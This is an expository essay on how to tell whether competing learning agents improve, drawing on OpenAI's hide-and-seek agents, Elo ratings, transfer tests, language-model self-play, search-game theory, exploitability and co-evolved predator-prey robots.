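The score between the current hiders and seekers can't show whether both sides have improved, because it depends only on how the teams compare with each other. Suppose the hiders stay out of sight 60 per cent of the time early in training, and again 100 million games later. One way to test for improvement is to play the old teams against the new ones. If the new hiders stay out of sight 90 per cent of the time against the old seekers, and the old hiders manage only 20 per cent against the new seekers, both sides have improved. If both figures are still 60 per cent, probably neither side has. Researchers who simulated evolution in the 1990s made comparisons of this kind, but *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports none.

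Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, measured hiding and seeking separately. In their game, Cache, one agent hides an object such as a tomato in a simulated home and another looks for it. As training went on, hiders chose places that the seekers were less likely to find. Seekers also found more of the objects that human experts had hidden, so they had improved against hiders other than their own opponents. Human seekers found 77 per cent of the objects the agent hid in rooms it had trained in, about the same as the 80 per cent they found when other people hid them. In new rooms, they found 90 per cent of the agent's objects.

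One seeker from partway through training was very slightly worse than an untrained seeker at finding objects left close to the hider's starting point. Weihs and colleagues suggest that it had learned not to expect such a bold hiding place. An agent can therefore improve overall and still do worse than an untrained one against a particular strategy.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent example of a flat score. A language model played both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a trading game. Its scores on reasoning problems outside the games rose between steps 16 and 384, although its win rate against its own version from 16 training steps earlier suggested stagnation. It won 52.3 per cent of games at step 16, 51.7 per cent at step 128 and 50.9 per cent at step 384.

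### What ratings add and leave out

Chess has a standard answer to this problem, the Elo rating. Each player gets a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a 100-point lead means a 64 per cent chance of winning. To apply it to hide-and-seek, researchers would save policies throughout training, define a win, and have hiders and seekers from different stages of training play each other. If both sides' ratings kept rising while the score between the current teams stayed flat, both teams would be improving.

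Ratings can also reveal progress that is too slow to notice from one version to the next. If each version of the language model beat the one from 16 steps earlier 51.7 per cent of the time, then after 24 such intervals the formula would give the latest version an 84 per cent chance of beating the original.

That calculation assumes small advantages add up, which they may not. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time and B beats C 52 per cent of the time. Elo's formula implies that A should beat C about 57 per cent of the time, but in the example A beats C 90 per cent of the time. Near-copies of the same player can make the errors worse. A pool of saved hide-and-seek policies would be full of near-copies, because after ramp defence no new strategy took over for 270 million games.

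Elo ratings are least accurate when strategies beat each other in a circle. In rock-paper-scissors, they carry no information, as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes chess and Go as mostly free of such circles and the video game StarCraft II as full of them. Nobody seems to have measured how common they are in hide-and-seek.

Elo ratings are also only relative, since adding 500 points to every agent's rating would not change any predicted result. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* solved this for Hex by giving perfect play a rating of zero, which was possible because a program can play Hex perfectly on small boards. No perfect hider is known for OpenAI's main arena, so perfect play can't serve as a fixed point there.

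Baker and colleagues most wanted to know whether the agents had learned new skills or improved old ones, and whether those skills were useful outside the game. Even a perfect rating wouldn't show this. A hider's rating goes up when it learns to lock ramps, but also when it gets faster at building the same fort.

### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues therefore designed five tests for a single agent, with the same actions and kinds of object as in hide-and-seek. They compared three groups of agents on these tests. The first group had already played hide-and-seek. The other two were baselines, one that started from scratch and one that had first trained with a curiosity bonus, which rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in.

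| Test | What the agent has to do | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind walls, then report how many went left | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
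| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with eight boxes | Same final reward as agents trained from scratch, but slower to learn |

In the counting test, unlike the others, the agent can't move and its network stays frozen. Only a small new classifier is trained, to predict the count from the agent's memory long after the boxes have disappeared. The test therefore measures what the agent already keeps track of. If each box is equally likely to go left or right, always answering "three" would be correct 31 per cent of the time.

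In the other four tests, the whole network continues to learn, so these tests measure whether hide-and-seek gives it a head start. The rewards are much more direct than in hide-and-seek. In lock and return, the agent gets 5 points for locking the box and 1 point for every step it then spends back at its starting place, plus a small reward for moving closer to wherever it should go next. In shelter construction, 100 rays point from the edges of the room at the cylinder, and the agent loses a thousandth of a point per step for each ray that reaches it. Closing even one side of the shelter reduces this penalty, whereas in hide-and-seek a fort with one open side may earn no reward.

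These direct rewards make the tests easier for beginners, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The results are also averages over only three training runs (six for the blueprint test). Still, it is striking that the hiders had no advantage in building a shelter around a cylinder, even after playing hundreds of millions of games in which building shelters was their main way to earn reward.

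### Later stages were not always better

Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on policies saved at each of the six stages. If competition had made the agents generally more capable, the later policies should have done better on every test.

The agents became more capable only on the tests of navigation and memory. Results on the lock-and-return test improved with every stage, and the stage-six policy did 20 per cent better than the stage-one policy. This makes sense, since a hider does something very similar when it locks ramps at the edge of the arena and then returns to its fort.

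Performance on the two building tests was largely unrelated to the stage a policy came from. The stage-one policy, from agents that could only run and chase, did about as well as policies from agents that had learned to build forts, climb ramps and surf.

The stage-one policy was much better at counting than both baselines and all the later policies, which had lost the ability. The paper doesn't explain why, but a hider in the open has to keep track of seekers that disappear behind walls, which is much like keeping track of hidden boxes. Once it can lock itself in a fort, it has less need to know where the seekers are. Among the curiosity-trained agents, too, those that were better at handling objects were worse at counting. An arms race can therefore remove abilities as well as add them, because training preserves only what still earns reward against the current opponent.

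*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) offers further evidence that the team that is ahead may not be the one learning the most. The study trained hiders to escape a seeker that followed a fixed program, then tested whether a classifier could tell from a hider's network if the seeker could see it. One hider, which could speed up and earned extra reward for staying out of sight, escaped in 33 per cent of games, but the classifier was right only 63 per cent of the time. A slower hider with the same extra reward escaped in only 19 per cent of games, and the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time. Hiders that were too slow to escape at all also learned less. Hiders with a moderate handicap learned the most, presumably because a fast hider can win without paying much attention to the seeker. The study compared only seven variants, and none faced an opponent that learned.

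### Are the skills there but hard to reuse?

OpenAI argued that the hiders could clearly build shelters, since they were observed doing so, but couldn't apply the skill elsewhere without a lot of further training. Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network has no separate part for "move this box there" that another task could use. The skill may depend on the position of the seekers, the time left in the preparation phase and whatever else usually accompanies it. They suspect that the three better results came from reusing features, such as a good internal description of where things are, and that the other two tests would have required reusing whole skills.

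This is plausible, but the tests' design allows simpler explanations. Before each test, the researchers reset the last layer of the network, presumably the one that turns its internal state into actions. An agent that knew where a box should go would then have to relearn how to push it there. They also set observations that exist only in hide-and-seek, including the preparation clock, to zero. If zero means the preparation phase is over, the agent starts the shelter test with a signal that building time has ended.

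One could test these explanations fairly easily. Because the actions are the same as in hide-and-seek, one could keep the last layer instead of resetting it. If the agents then built shelters quickly, the reset was the problem. One could also put a trained hider in the test room with the clock running and a motionless seeker in view. A hider that started building only under these conditions would have the skill but depend on particular cues to use it. If neither change helped, that would be evidence of a deeper kind of entanglement.

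OpenAI predicted that agents which have to use their skills in more varied environments will learn skills that are easier to reuse. Testing this would require training agents in several games with the same objects and then repeating the five tests.

Features seem to transfer more easily than skills. Weihs and colleagues froze the part of their Cache agent that processes images and used it for six other tasks in the simulated homes, such as estimating depth. In four of the tasks it did as well as a network trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs, and in the other two it did better. The game was only partly responsible for this, though. Reinforcement learning alone hadn't produced good features, so the researchers had to add other training exercises, such as predicting the next image from the current one and the agent's action.

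### Does competition scale better than curiosity?

OpenAI concluded that competition would scale better than curiosity as a way to produce skills that matter to people. Its main evidence was that curious agents moved boxes less as the researchers took more features of each situation into account, while hide-and-seek agents built shelters without anyone choosing which features mattered.

The comparison between the curious agents and the hide-and-seek agents is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on how their behaviour looked. Baker and colleagues plotted how far the curious agents and their boxes moved, but did not plot the same for the hide-and-seek agents. The setups also differed. The curious agents and their objects started in one quarter of the arena, to give the agents more to explore, and some of these agents trained alone while others trained in groups.

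More importantly, "scales better" is a claim about what happens as the environment gets more complex. The curiosity experiments kept the arena the same and varied the description of it used to compute the bonus. To support the claim, one would have to train both kinds of agent in increasingly complex arenas and show that the gap between them widens. The five transfer tests did compare the two kinds of agent on equal terms, and the differences were small.

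Competition also needs more human guidance than the comparison suggests. The researchers had to find rules that kept the hide-and-seek contest going, including a boundary and locks shared by each team, just as researchers using curiosity have to decide what counts as new. They tried only two curiosity methods, counting visits and random network distillation, and newer ones might do better.

### Language models that learn from games

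Since 2025, researchers have asked the same question about language models and found some much larger gains. Liu and colleagues found that self-play on three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, although none of the games contained such problems. Models trained against a fixed opponent gained less, even though one of them went from winning no games against that opponent to winning 62.5 per cent. The gain from self-play also depended heavily on the starting model, and was only 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

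Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran the method on Qwen3-4B-Base with the same code and got a smaller effect. Their results on the same eight tests average 37.5, up from 33.1 before training. One mathematics score fell from 50 to 45 and another stayed at 10. They argue that a reward for winning reinforces rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen" as much as general methods such as working through every case. When they also rewarded reasoning that another model rated as general, scores rose on most tests.

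In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of self-play and imitation. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing 29 families of games against itself, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then added only 2.4 points, and across four models it added between 0.3 and 2.8. When they removed the larger model's written reasoning from the training data, the average dropped to 28.8, so the benefit came from the reasoning rather than the moves.

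The same study offers some support for OpenAI's prediction about variety. With the number of games held constant, the average rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23 families. But these models were trained to imitate a teacher, so the result doesn't show that variety makes skills from self-play easier to reuse.

It is also unclear how much the competition itself contributes. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of one model on different games and tested them on seven sets of problems. The original model averaged 60.7. The copy trained on a cooperative card game averaged 62.1, between the copies trained on two competitive games, poker (61.4) and tic-tac-toe (63.5). *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used no self-play. It trained a small model on 100 games, and the model then solved 63.5 per cent of a set of unfamiliar reasoning problems,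 more than versions trained on mathematics or code.

These results don't apply directly to the hide-and-seek agents. A language model starts its first game with broad knowledge from earlier training, and it reasons in words, which work equally well for a card game and an algebra problem. The 2019 agents started with random weights and trained in only one kind of environment, so nothing in their training rewarded them for learning skills in a form they could use outside the game.

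## What does game theory say about where such a contest ends?

If both teams played as well as possible, their average score would be the value of the game. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, a result called the minimax theorem.

Suppose that one player picks a row of a payoff table M and wants a large number, while the other picks a column and wants a small one. If x and y are the probabilities with which they choose, the average payoff is xᵀMy. Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, give the theorem as

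max over x of ( min over y of xᵀMy ) = min over y of ( max over x of xᵀMy ) = V.

On the left, the row player commits to x and the column player makes the best reply. On the right, the column player commits first. The two sides are equal, so the order of commitment makes no difference.

Training changes x and y but not the table M, so it leaves V unchanged. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that learners will ever reach V.

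For OpenAI's game, each row of the table would be a complete plan for what the hiders do after anything they might observe. The table would be far too large to write out, but it would be finite, because agents choose from a limited set of moves for 240 steps and a computer stores positions with limited precision.

Teams are harder to analyse because the theorem assumes that a player can use any mixture of plans, and two hiders who can't communicate can't toss a coin together to decide which room to use. When mixtures are restricted, the two sides of the equation may differ. *Social Distancing, Gathering, Search Games* analyses a game in which two searchers hunt one hider on a triangle and must both use the same probability of staying put at each step. The game has a resting point, though this was not clear in advance. At that point, the searchers stay put about 28 per cent of the time and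 the hider about 51 per cent.

### Von Neumann's game and its successors

Von Neumann published a hide-and-seek game in 1953, which Flood (1968) describes in *The Hide and Seek Game of von Neumann*. The players see a square grid with a positive number in every cell. The hider secretly chooses a cell, and the seeker chooses a row or column. If the seeker's choice contains the hider's cell, the hider pays the seeker the number in that cell. Otherwise nobody pays.

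Flood works through a grid of four cells:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 |

A hider who always used the cheapest cell would soon pay 1 every time. The hider does better by using that cell with probability 10/11 and the most expensive cell with probability 1/11. No line contains both, so the hider pays 10/11 on average whichever line the seeker picks. The seeker can guarantee the same average by choosing row 2 and column 1 with probability 5/11 each and column 2 with probability 1/11.

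For larger grids, the hider needs to choose a set of cells with exactly one in each row and column, and hide in each with probability inversely proportional to the penalty for being found there. The best set has the largest sum of reciprocal penalties, and the value of the game is 1 divided by that sum. Finding this set is the same calculation as assigning n workers to n jobs for the greatest total output, which is why the game interested von Neumann. Flood programmed the game as a demonstration because people found it interesting and a 1960s computer could easily solve it.

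If the payment is 1 for every cell, the value of the game on an n-by-n grid is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. Dulmage and Peck, in *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, call the infinite version "dull" for this reason, at least when the payments are bounded.

In later search games, the payoff is usually the time the seeker needs to find the hider. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces these games to a 1963 paper by Bram, in which the seeker opens boxes one by one, and to a 1965 book by Rufus Isaacs, in which the hider picks a point in a region and the seeker picks a path through it. Shmuel Gal extended Isaacs's game to networks in 1979, and he and Steve Alpern later wrote a standard book on the subject. Isaacs also posed a version in which the hider can move around a dark room. In Gal's solution, the hider goes to a random place,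 waits there for a time that is neither too short nor too long, and then moves to another random place.

The box game gives a simple picture of two sides improving. With n boxes that each take one minute to search, the hider chooses one at random and the searcher needs (n + 1)/2 minutes on average. If a look inside the right box succeeds only with probability q, the value rises to

n/q − (n − 1)/2.

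With three boxes and q = 1/2, the search takes five minutes on average. If the searcher learns never to miss, the average falls to two minutes. But if the hider also gains access to six more boxes, it returns to five.

Small changes to the rules can make even this game hard to solve. Lidbetter gives an example with two boxes, where a look succeeds with probability 1/2 in the first and 15/16 in the second. If the hider mixes between the boxes so that both are equally attractive for the first look, a searcher who replies optimally needs at least 2.53 minutes to find a hider in the first box and at most 2.33 to find one in the second. The hider would therefore do better to use the first box more often. Lidbetter considers a general formula for the best strategies an unrealistic goal when the boxes differ in this way, even though the game has a definite value.

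### Both sides improve, and either can gain

A game with a simple formula shows why knowing that both sides improved isn't enough to tell which one benefits. A hider picks one of several rooms, and a seeker searches one. If both pick room i, the seeker finds the hider with probability pᵢ, which is lower in a cluttered room than in an empty one. *Succession of hide–seek and pursuit–evasion at heterogeneous locations* (Gal and Casas, 2014) introduced this game for predators and prey, with pᵢ as the chance that the predator catches prey it has found.

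Let hᵢ be the probability that the hider uses room i. A seeker who searches that room succeeds with probability hᵢpᵢ. If these products differ, the seeker can search the room with the largest one, so the hider should make them all equal to some number c. Then hᵢ = c/pᵢ, and since the probabilities must add up to 1,

c = 1 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ).

The seeker can likewise search room i with probability c/pᵢ, and then succeeds with probability c wherever the hider is. The hider can keep the seeker's chance of success from exceeding c, so c is the value of the game.

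If a search finds a hider in three rooms with probabilities 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the value of the game is 1/(1 + 2 + 4) = 1/7, and the hider chooses the rooms with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The hider benefits from occasionally using even the empty room, where a search always succeeds, because the seeker then has to search it sometimes.

Now let both sides improve. The seeker gets better at searching the third room, which raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2, and the hider finds a way into a fourth room:

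| Situation | Chance that each room reveals the hider | Value (seeker's chance of success) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Only the seeker improves | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/5 (20%) |
| Both improve, cluttered fourth room | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/9 (11%) |
| Both improve, average fourth room | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Both improve, empty fourth room | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/6 (17%) |

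The hider scores better than at the start if the new room is cluttered, and the seeker does if it is empty. In an average room, the score is exactly what it was at the start, although both players are more capable. Predicting which way the score will move therefore requires knowing how much each improvement affects the score in combination with the other, not just that both sides improved.

An improvement can also leave the value of the game unchanged. *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* (Alpern and Lee, 2018) extends the game to rooms that take different amounts of time to search. In one example, five rooms take from one to five minutes to search, and the slowest rooms also give the best chance of escape. Raising the seeker's time from five minutes to six leaves the value at 3/55. Once the seeker has ten minutes, more time does not help, even though searching every room would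 take fifteen.

The hider's best strategy changes when the seeker can search more rooms. In the three-room example, a seeker with two searches would find a hider who kept to the earlier mixture with probability 2/7. The hider does better by always using the third room, where the chance of discovery is 1/4 even if the seeker always looks there. More generally, Gal and Casas found that the hider should randomise only while the number of searches is below a threshold. Above it, the hider should always choose the safest place, even though that is predictable. A fort in OpenAI's game is such a place, since its walls protect the hiders even when the seekers know where it is.

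### The six stages as a small table

One can model the contest over forts and ramps in the same way. The table below gives invented values for the hiders' average reward per scored step, for four hider strategies against three seeker strategies.

| | Seekers chase | Seekers use ramps | Seekers surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders run | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hiders build a fort | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Hiders also lock the ramps | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
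| Hiders lock everything | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Locking everything scores less than 0.8 against chasing because it takes up time that the hiders could have spent on the fort.

Suppose the teams take turns choosing the best reply to the other's strategy. Play starts with running and chasing, which gives the hiders a reward of −0.5. The hiders build a fort, which raises their reward to 0.8. (Locking the ramps as well would score the same at this point, so assume they choose the simpler option.) The seekers then use a ramp, which lowers the hiders' reward to −0.2. The hiders lock the ramps and bring it back to 0.8. The seekers surf, which reduces it to 0.1, and the hiders lock everything, which raises it to 0.6. Neither team can now gain by changing its strategy, so play has reached a Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.6.

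The hiders both make the last discovery and come out ahead, but the side that makes the last discovery need not be the side that is ahead. Suppose that locking everything takes so long that it gives the hiders only 0.05 against every seeker strategy. The hiders then do better to leave the boxes unlocked and accept 0.1. Play settles with the hiders locking the ramps and the seekers surfing. The seekers have made the last useful discovery, but the hiders are still slightly ahead. Baker and colleagues observed that small teams often ran out of time to lock every box, which suggests that the time this defence takes mattered in the real game too.

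The resting point at 0.6 also holds only if the seekers keep surfing in at least two games out of seven, although they gain nothing from it at the time. Once the hiders lock everything, the seekers get the same result whatever they do. But if they stop surfing, the hiders can return to locking only the ramps and earn 0.8, which would make surfing worthwhile again. A learning algorithm that reinforces only what earns more reward might not keep the seekers surfing often enough to prevent this.

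### When play goes round in circles

The sequence of best replies in the table ends, but changing one number would make it repeat forever. Suppose hiders who lock every box often have no time left for the ramps, so they get only 0.2 against seekers who use ramps. The seekers then respond to locked boxes by going back to ramps, and the hiders respond by locking only the ramps, which gets them 0.8. The seekers surf again, the hiders lock all the boxes again, and the same four situations recur.

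Rock-paper-scissors also cycles, although each player can guarantee its value of zero by choosing every option a third of the time. The modified hide-and-seek table has a value of about 0.42, which the hiders can guarantee by locking just the ramps in 4 games out of 11 and all the boxes in the other 7. A game that cycles can therefore still have an equilibrium, but that equilibrium requires a mixture of strategies, so a player who switches from one fixed strategy to another will keep missing it.

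Game theorists call a game non-transitive if A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, made the distinction precise. Let φ(v, w) be the result when agent v plays agent w. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating f, and the result is the difference between the ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

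In a cyclic game, every agent's average result over all possible opponents is zero, so an agent that does well against some must do badly against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of the kind they studied is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Plain self-play trains each new agent to beat the latest one. In a transitive game, the new agent then also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, this training may achieve nothing. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a "disc game", in which each agent is a point on a disc and beats the points less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. An agent that keeps learning to beat its previous version moves clockwise around the disc and eventually returns to where it started, even though each version beat the one before it.

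These results concern symmetric games, where both players have the same options. Hide-and-seek becomes symmetric if two policies play each other twice and swap roles in between. But any symmetric zero-sum game has a value of zero, so combining the two games cancels any advantage of hiding or seeking. The theory can then help explain whether training will cycle, but not which role the rules favour.

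### How common are cycles?

Almost any complex game contains enormous cycles of strategies. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go has one with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their artificial construction, each player uses its early moves as a code to identify its strategy, and both then play so that the designated strategy wins, which may require the other player to lose on purpose. Even in tic-tac-toe, players can signal enough this way to produce any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies.

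Nobody would seriously play like this, so it matters more in practice where cycles occur among strategies that learners actually use. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, in which height represents skill and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide at middling skill, and narrow again near perfect play. When they sampled about 1,000 game-playing programs for each of several games, the results had roughly this shape. Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists use to study the division of forces, did not fit the pattern and needed more variety at higher levels of play.

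The invented table suggests why the stages of hide-and-seek could follow one another without cycling. Locking the ramps does at least as well as building only a fort against every seeker strategy, so hiders who have learned it never have a reason to go back. A cycle can begin only when a new strategy does worse than the old one against some opposing strategy. Locking everything, the final defence, meets this condition because it is better against surfing but worse against chasing. OpenAI's main run ended too soon after this defence appeared to show whether an older strategy would have returned.

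### What a population of opponents can repair

The usual precaution against circling is to train against a stock of earlier policies, which averages over opponents. In fictitious play, an old method of this kind, each new agent learns to do well on average against all earlier ones. Suppose a hider in the modified table faces ramp users half the time and surfers half the time. Locking the ramps earns an average of 0.45 and locking everything earns 0.4, a difference of only 0.05. As the mixture of past opponents approaches the equilibrium, this difference shrinks toward zero, so the hider has little to gain by switching.

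In this method, the average of all the agents approaches the equilibrium, rather than the most recent agent. A rock-paper-scissors player who has just switched to scissors is still easy to beat, but one who picks at random from equal numbers of old rock, paper and scissors policies is not. Benefiting from averaging therefore requires keeping the old policies and playing a mixture of them, or training one policy to imitate that mixture.

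Balduzzi and colleagues compared plain self-play with three population methods. The first trained new agents against an equal mixture of the earlier ones, and the second against the mixture that forms a Nash equilibrium among them. In the third, each strong agent trained only against opponents it already beat or tied, to develop its particular strengths. They reasoned that if rock trains against paper, which beats it, rock becomes more like scissors and the population loses variety.

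The researchers tested the methods on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there, and on a smoother game based on the same idea. The third method did best in both games, and the final agent from self-play did worst. When the researchers treated all the agents that self-play had produced as a population, self-play slightly outperformed the first two methods in Blotto, but not in the smoother game. At least in Blotto, then, much of self-play's poor performance came from discarding the old agents.

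The population also has to be large enough. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learning among their sampled programs by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling among strategies. Above a critical size, which varied between games, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. A single agent was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population was large enough in the disc game.

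That critical size depends on how many styles of play exist at the current level of skill, which nobody can know in advance for a complex game. The spinning-top shape suggests that learners need fewer opponents if they begin with some skill, for example by imitating people, because they start above the widest part. OpenAI's hiders and seekers began with random weights and apparently had no stock of old opponents, so on this account they had little protection against circling. Varied arenas and team sizes may have helped by exposing them to a range of situations, but could not substitute for seekers with a different style.

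### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Exploitability compares a policy's worst possible score with the value of the game. If u(h, s) is the hiders' average reward when hider policy h meets seeker policy s, then

exploitability of h = V − min over s of u(h, s),

exploitability of s = max over h of u(h, s) − V.

In the original table, where the value is 0.6, the four hider strategies compare as follows:

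| Hider strategy | Score when the hiders adopt it | Worst possible score | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Build a fort | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Also lock the ramps | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lock everything | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The hiders' score rises and falls during the contest, but their exploitability falls with every new strategy. Exploitability would be a much better measure of progress than the reward that OpenAI plotted. When play cycles, exploitability also keeps returning to the same levels, so it can distinguish a cycle from real improvement.

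To calculate exploitability for one side, one needs to know V. If one adds the figures for a hider policy and a seeker policy, V cancels out:

total = max over h′ of u(h′, s) − min over s′ of u(h, s′).

The two terms also bound the value V. If one hider policy scores at least 0.3 against every seeker, and no hider can score above 0.5 against a particular seeker policy, V is between 0.3 and 0.5.

The hard part is finding the best possible opponent, though in some games this takes only a short calculation. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) considers a searcher who opens boxes with different search costs. Ten boxes can be opened in more than 3.6 million orders, but if the searcher knows how likely the hider is to be in each box, the best reply is to open them in descending order of probability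 divided by cost. The paper's algorithm repeatedly uses such replies to improve both players' strategies. On random games with ten boxes, it took about 1,200 rounds to reach a pair of strategies whose guarantees differed by no more than 5 per cent.

No such rule exists for OpenAI's arena, so to test the hiders, researchers would have to freeze them and train new seekers against them for as long as the computing budget allowed. Any weakness the new seekers found would set a lower bound on how exploitable the hiders are. If they found none, the hiders might be safe or the search might have been too short. The seekers in the main run had 270 million games to find a way past locked ramps, and for most of that time a test of this kind would probably have underestimated how exploitable the hiders were.

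### Strategies that nobody has found yet

The same limit applies to any value calculated from known strategies. Suppose researchers had drawn up the invented table before anyone discovered surfing. With only the first two columns and the first three rows, the value would be 0.8, and hiders who locked the ramps would have an exploitability of zero. Adding surfing lowers the value to 0.1, and adding the last defence raises it to 0.6.

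The value of the full game would have been 0.6 all along, because the minimax theorem applies to every strategy that the rules and physics allow, including undiscovered ones. But the theorem gives no way to list those strategies, and the known part of the table doesn't show which team will gain the next new option or how much it will change the calculated value.

Dismissing a strategy because it seems worse than the others is risky. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a "partially observed cycle". For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock was useless, until a player discovered scissors, which rock beats.

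## How have other learned chases and searches turned out?

Researchers have trained pursuers and evaders against each other since the 1990s, so chases are a good place to look for such cycles. Much of this work uses artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A computer starts with a population of neural networks with random weights, lets each one control a robot, and copies the most successful networks with small random changes. In co-evolution, two populations, such as predators and prey, evolve against each other. As in self-play, each side's score depends on an opponent that is also changing.

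### Playing against ancestors

In the mid-1990s, Cliff and Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, including the placement of their eyes. The pursuers usually ended up with eyes at the front and the evaders with eyes at the sides or back, as Nolfi and Floreano (1998) recount in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. Cliff and Miller couldn't tell from the scores whether these creatures were improving, for the same reason that a flat reward is ambiguous in hide-and-seek. They therefore matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every earlier generation. They called the results CIAO data, for "current individual vs ancestral opponents". If strategies are cycling, the result of such a match depends on which strategy the ancestor used rather than how old it is.

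A player can beat all its ancestors and still lose to a strategy it has never met. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical) and all possible opponents (global). Nobody can test a player against every possible opponent, but opponents from a separate training run are a reasonable substitute. Cliff and Miller found that their pursuers and evaders did well mainly against the strategies their opponents were using at the time.

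### A fast prey that could hardly see

In *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, Floreano and Nolfi simulated predators and prey modelled on the Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot. In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada reported that a variety of efficient chases and escapes appeared within a few generations. The 1998 study then examined whether such a contest leads to lasting improvement.

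The robots moved in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view and could move at up to 80 millimetres per second. The prey could go twice as fast, but had only infrared sensors with a range of 3 to 4 centimetres. The predator won if it touched the prey within 50 seconds. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, and each robot faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations.

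To measure progress, Nolfi and Floreano matched the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all generations, both earlier and later. Averaged over ten runs, neither side improved. Both kept returning to the same two types of strategy:

| | Prey waits by a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator usually wins | Prey usually wins |
| Predator waits and ambushes | Prey usually wins | Predator usually wins |

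In any cell of this table, the losing side can win by switching strategy, which then gives the other side a reason to switch. The prey generally switched first. In the best run, the prey began moving fast at generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and returned to it at generation 58 and again at generation 98. When the researchers repeated the experiment with real robots, they found no significant difference in performance or in how the contest developed, although noise eliminated some of the more fragile strategies.

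A prey that waited and then fled when the predator approached could in principle beat both predator strategies. Some prey evolved this behaviour but often noticed the predator too late, especially when it came from behind and to one side, where they had no sensors. Even when approaching from the front, a predator at full speed covers the last 4 centimetres in half a second, so the prey can adjust its wheels only five times.

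### Better eyes and a longer memory

Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and changed nothing else about the training. Both sides improved over the generations, and the prey were generally ahead. The prey had already been twice as fast as the predators, so speed alone had not stopped the cycling. With a camera, they could refine one way of escaping instead of switching to another whenever the predators adapted.

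The researchers also tried the usual precaution against cycling, choosing opponents from all earlier generations. With the short-sighted prey, strategies became more stable and both sides improved steadily against the full range of opponents. In direct matches, however, these robots were only slightly better than those trained against recent opponents. When the prey had cameras, training against recent opponents tended to produce the better robots. One possible reason is that as the stock of old opponents grows, a robot has less incentive to learn to beat the current ones.

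Nolfi and Floreano reasoned that a robot is less likely to abandon a skill that is useful whatever its opponent does, such as avoiding obstacles. They therefore tested robots with the original sensors in five arenas of different shapes, some with obstacles. A few runs improved considerably, but the average improvement was slight and stopped after about 20 generations. Random walls were important in OpenAI's game, but these results suggest that varied arenas alone do not prevent cycling.

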